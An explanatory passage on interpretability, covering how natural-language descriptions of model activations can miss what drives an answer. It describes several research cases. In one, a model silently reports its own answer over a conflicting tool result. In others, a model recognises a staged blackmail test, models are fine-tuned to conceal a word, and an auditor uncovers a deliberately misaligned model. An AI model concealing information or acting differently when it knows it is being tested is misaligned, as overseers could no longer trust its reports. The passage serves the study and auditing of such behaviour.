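More training might remove invented details. Four omissions would remain even if every description were accurate and complete for its cell:

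- The information that decides the answer may be at another position.
- The model may already have passed on what the state contains.
- The state may contain information that the model doesn't use from that cell.
- The effect of the state may depend on a match with a state elsewhere.

A model's answer can depend on a position other than the one being read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but rigged a code tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Features for a number ending in 91 were active at the tokens of the original problem before the model called the tool, and the model attended to them more strongly than to the tool's result. An accurate description of the result's position would therefore have suggested 492. Similarly, anyone who reads only the changed word would miss the conclusions that Li found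 stored in later cache entries.

A reader may also choose the wrong positions. To measure whether Opus recognised a staged blackmail scenario as a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response. The descriptions revealed this recognition less often than the model stated it openly. Even tokens next to an open statement had descriptions that didn't mention it.

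*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on twelve models fine-tuned to conceal a word such as "moon". The autoencoders' descriptions named the word at only 14 to 27 per cent of positions, so a reader who picked a position at random would usually miss the word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most informative positions in similar models came before the user's prompt, where few people would look for an explanation of the answer.

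Averaging over several positions can work better than reading any single one. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 image captions and recorded the top-layer state at each of 128 generated tokens. They then measured how well similarities between the captions' states matched similarities between the images, as measured by a vision model. The average over all generated tokens matched better than any individual token. Combining the first, middle and final thirds of the text also worked better than using any one third, which suggests they carry complementary information. Some of the gain could come from averaging out variation specific to each word.

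Averaging didn't help with the prompt's tokens, probably because the early ones lack later context. The prompt averages were also much less informative, with an alignment score of 0.184 compared with 0.410 for the generated text. The pooled average is a useful summary for an outside observer, but the model doesn't use it. Later tokens have no access to the top row, so each of these states affects the rest of the text only through the word it produces.

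A study of arithmetic in small transformers shows that a state can lose its influence while its content remains readable. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-block models to find one digit of a number N after converting it to base B. D gives the digit's place, counted from the right and starting at 0, so the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For 255 in base 16, the answer is 15 for both D = 0 and D = 1. The models got 99.83 per cent of new combinations of N and B right. Darade and Thorat then stopped the output positions from reading the column for D in chosen blocks. Doing this in the last six blocks left accuracy at 99.75 per cent, but doing it in every block except the first reduced accuracy to 35 per cent. The outputs had evidently read what they needed from D's column by the fourth block. A description of that column in a later block could therefore be accurate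 even though the outputs no longer need the information it describes.

In the same models, D's column also contains quantities that the outputs don't read. From the formula, one would expect a model to compute the quotient N / B^D on the way to the answer, and a linear probe recovered this quotient from D's column with an R² of 0.96. To test whether the outputs use it, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the outputs read from this column with those from another prompt. The answer never changed when the other prompt had a different N or B, but when it had a different D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. The outputs therefore read D from this column, not the quotient.

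This is probably because training shuffled the order of N, B and D. When D comes first, the causal mask prevents its column from containing anything about the other two, so reading only D from that column works in every order. Probes could also recover much of the quotient from untrained networks, so a good probe score is weak evidence of what a model has learned to use.

Even in very simple models, the effect of a state can depend on a match elsewhere in the sequence. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained models with two blocks and one attention head per block on nested brackets such as "([{}])". Each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Probes recovered nesting depth and the distance between brackets. Removing the directions for depth did not affect accuracy in the harder versions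 of the task, and removing a few directions for distance had almost no effect. Preventing the second block from reading the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random read reduced it by 1.4 points.

The models do use depth and distance to some extent, since changes to the queries and keys showed that these directions help determine where the second block attends. A description of the closing position before that block could therefore give both quantities correctly and still not identify the bracket, which depends on the key at an earlier position. Pointers and labels work similarly in the stories about people and objects.

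### When one position is enough

Once attention has moved information from the matching bracket to the closing bracket's position, that position contains everything the model needs. Sharma and colleagues copied the state at that position from a clean run into a corrupted one. This recovered all of the lost accuracy when done after the second block's attention, but none when done just before it. The architecture guarantees the full recovery, since no attention follows. The earlier failure is more informative because it shows that the position did not yet contain the necessary information.

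Larger models can reach this point well before the last layer. Llama-3-8B, for example, reaches it about halfway through its layers on short sums. From there on, a complete description of the state at one position could be enough to explain the answer.

Reading one position can also be enough to detect a property such as falsehood, even if it isn't enough to explain the output. A monitor that flags false statements only needs a state that reliably differs between true and false ones. Sadeghi and Becker found that reading the last token detected truthfulness and sentiment better than max pooling, which takes the largest value across all tokens. This is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues, who got better results from averaging over generated text but not from averaging over prompts.

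Probes also take less computation. A probe needs one multiplication for each number in the state. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens per state, so describing one row of a ten-thousand-token prompt would take five million tokens. Describing a few well-chosen cells can still be a very useful source of hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor access to the deliberately misaligned version of Haiku 3.5. With the autoencoder, the auditor could find the root cause of the misbehaviour without seeing any training data. The revealing descriptions appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

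### Testing a description by replacement

A researcher can test whether a description of the last position at layer c contains the information needed for the answer. She reconstructs the state from the description, scales it to the original state's length, substitutes it for the original, and measures how much the output changes. An unchanged answer is encouraging, but later blocks may have read the missing information again from other positions. She therefore repeats the replacement while preventing the last position from reading any earlier position except the start marker in every block above c.

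She also needs to run the model with the original state and the same reads blocked, to see whether that state was sufficient. These are the possible results.

| Original state, reads blocked | Rebuilt state, reads open | Rebuilt state, reads blocked | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer kept | Answer kept | Answer kept | The rebuilt state contains what the answer needs |
| Answer kept | Answer kept | Answer lost | Later reads had replaced something the description omits |
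| Answer kept | Answer lost | Answer lost | The description omits something that later reads don't replace |
| Answer lost | Either | Either | The test cannot show that the state is enough |

The second row can occur when the model has the same fact in two places. In the earlier example, where either u or v was enough, u could be part of the last position's state and v something that position reads later. If the description loses u, the output stays at 1 while the position can read v and falls to 0 when the researcher blocks that read. If the researcher had left all reads open during the replacement, the description would have looked complete.

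Some answers are so likely that they survive almost any change, so the check needs a baseline. The average state h̄ can provide one. If y is the logit difference with the later reads blocked, the share of the state's effect that the description preserves is

( y(ĥ) − y(h̄) ) / ( y(h) − y(h̄) )

This score is 1 if the rebuilt state works as well as the original and 0 if it works no better than the average. The researcher should measure it on many prompts with different answers, because a description might preserve the difference between France and Italy but lose the one between "capital" and "currency".

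Accurate reconstruction wouldn't prove that the description is true, since a reconstructor can learn to rebuild states from false statements. Paraphrasing the description before reconstruction makes it harder for the two parts to rely on a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code, because the variance explained fell only slightly when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French. To test a particular claim, a researcher can change it in the text and check whether the output changes as expected, as in the couplet example.

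Blocking is harder for a cell in an earlier column. To make the second line of the couplet depend only on the newline's description, a researcher would have to stop the second line's tokens from reading the first line and the lower layers of the newline's column. She would also have to stop the newline from reading earlier tokens in the layers above the edited one. The model might then lose the metre and the subject along with the rhyme, so a failure would be weak evidence about the plan. A milder test would repeat the edit at the newline and block the second line only from reading "carrot" and "grab it". If "mouse" then appeared much more often, those columns had probably been supplying the old rhyme.
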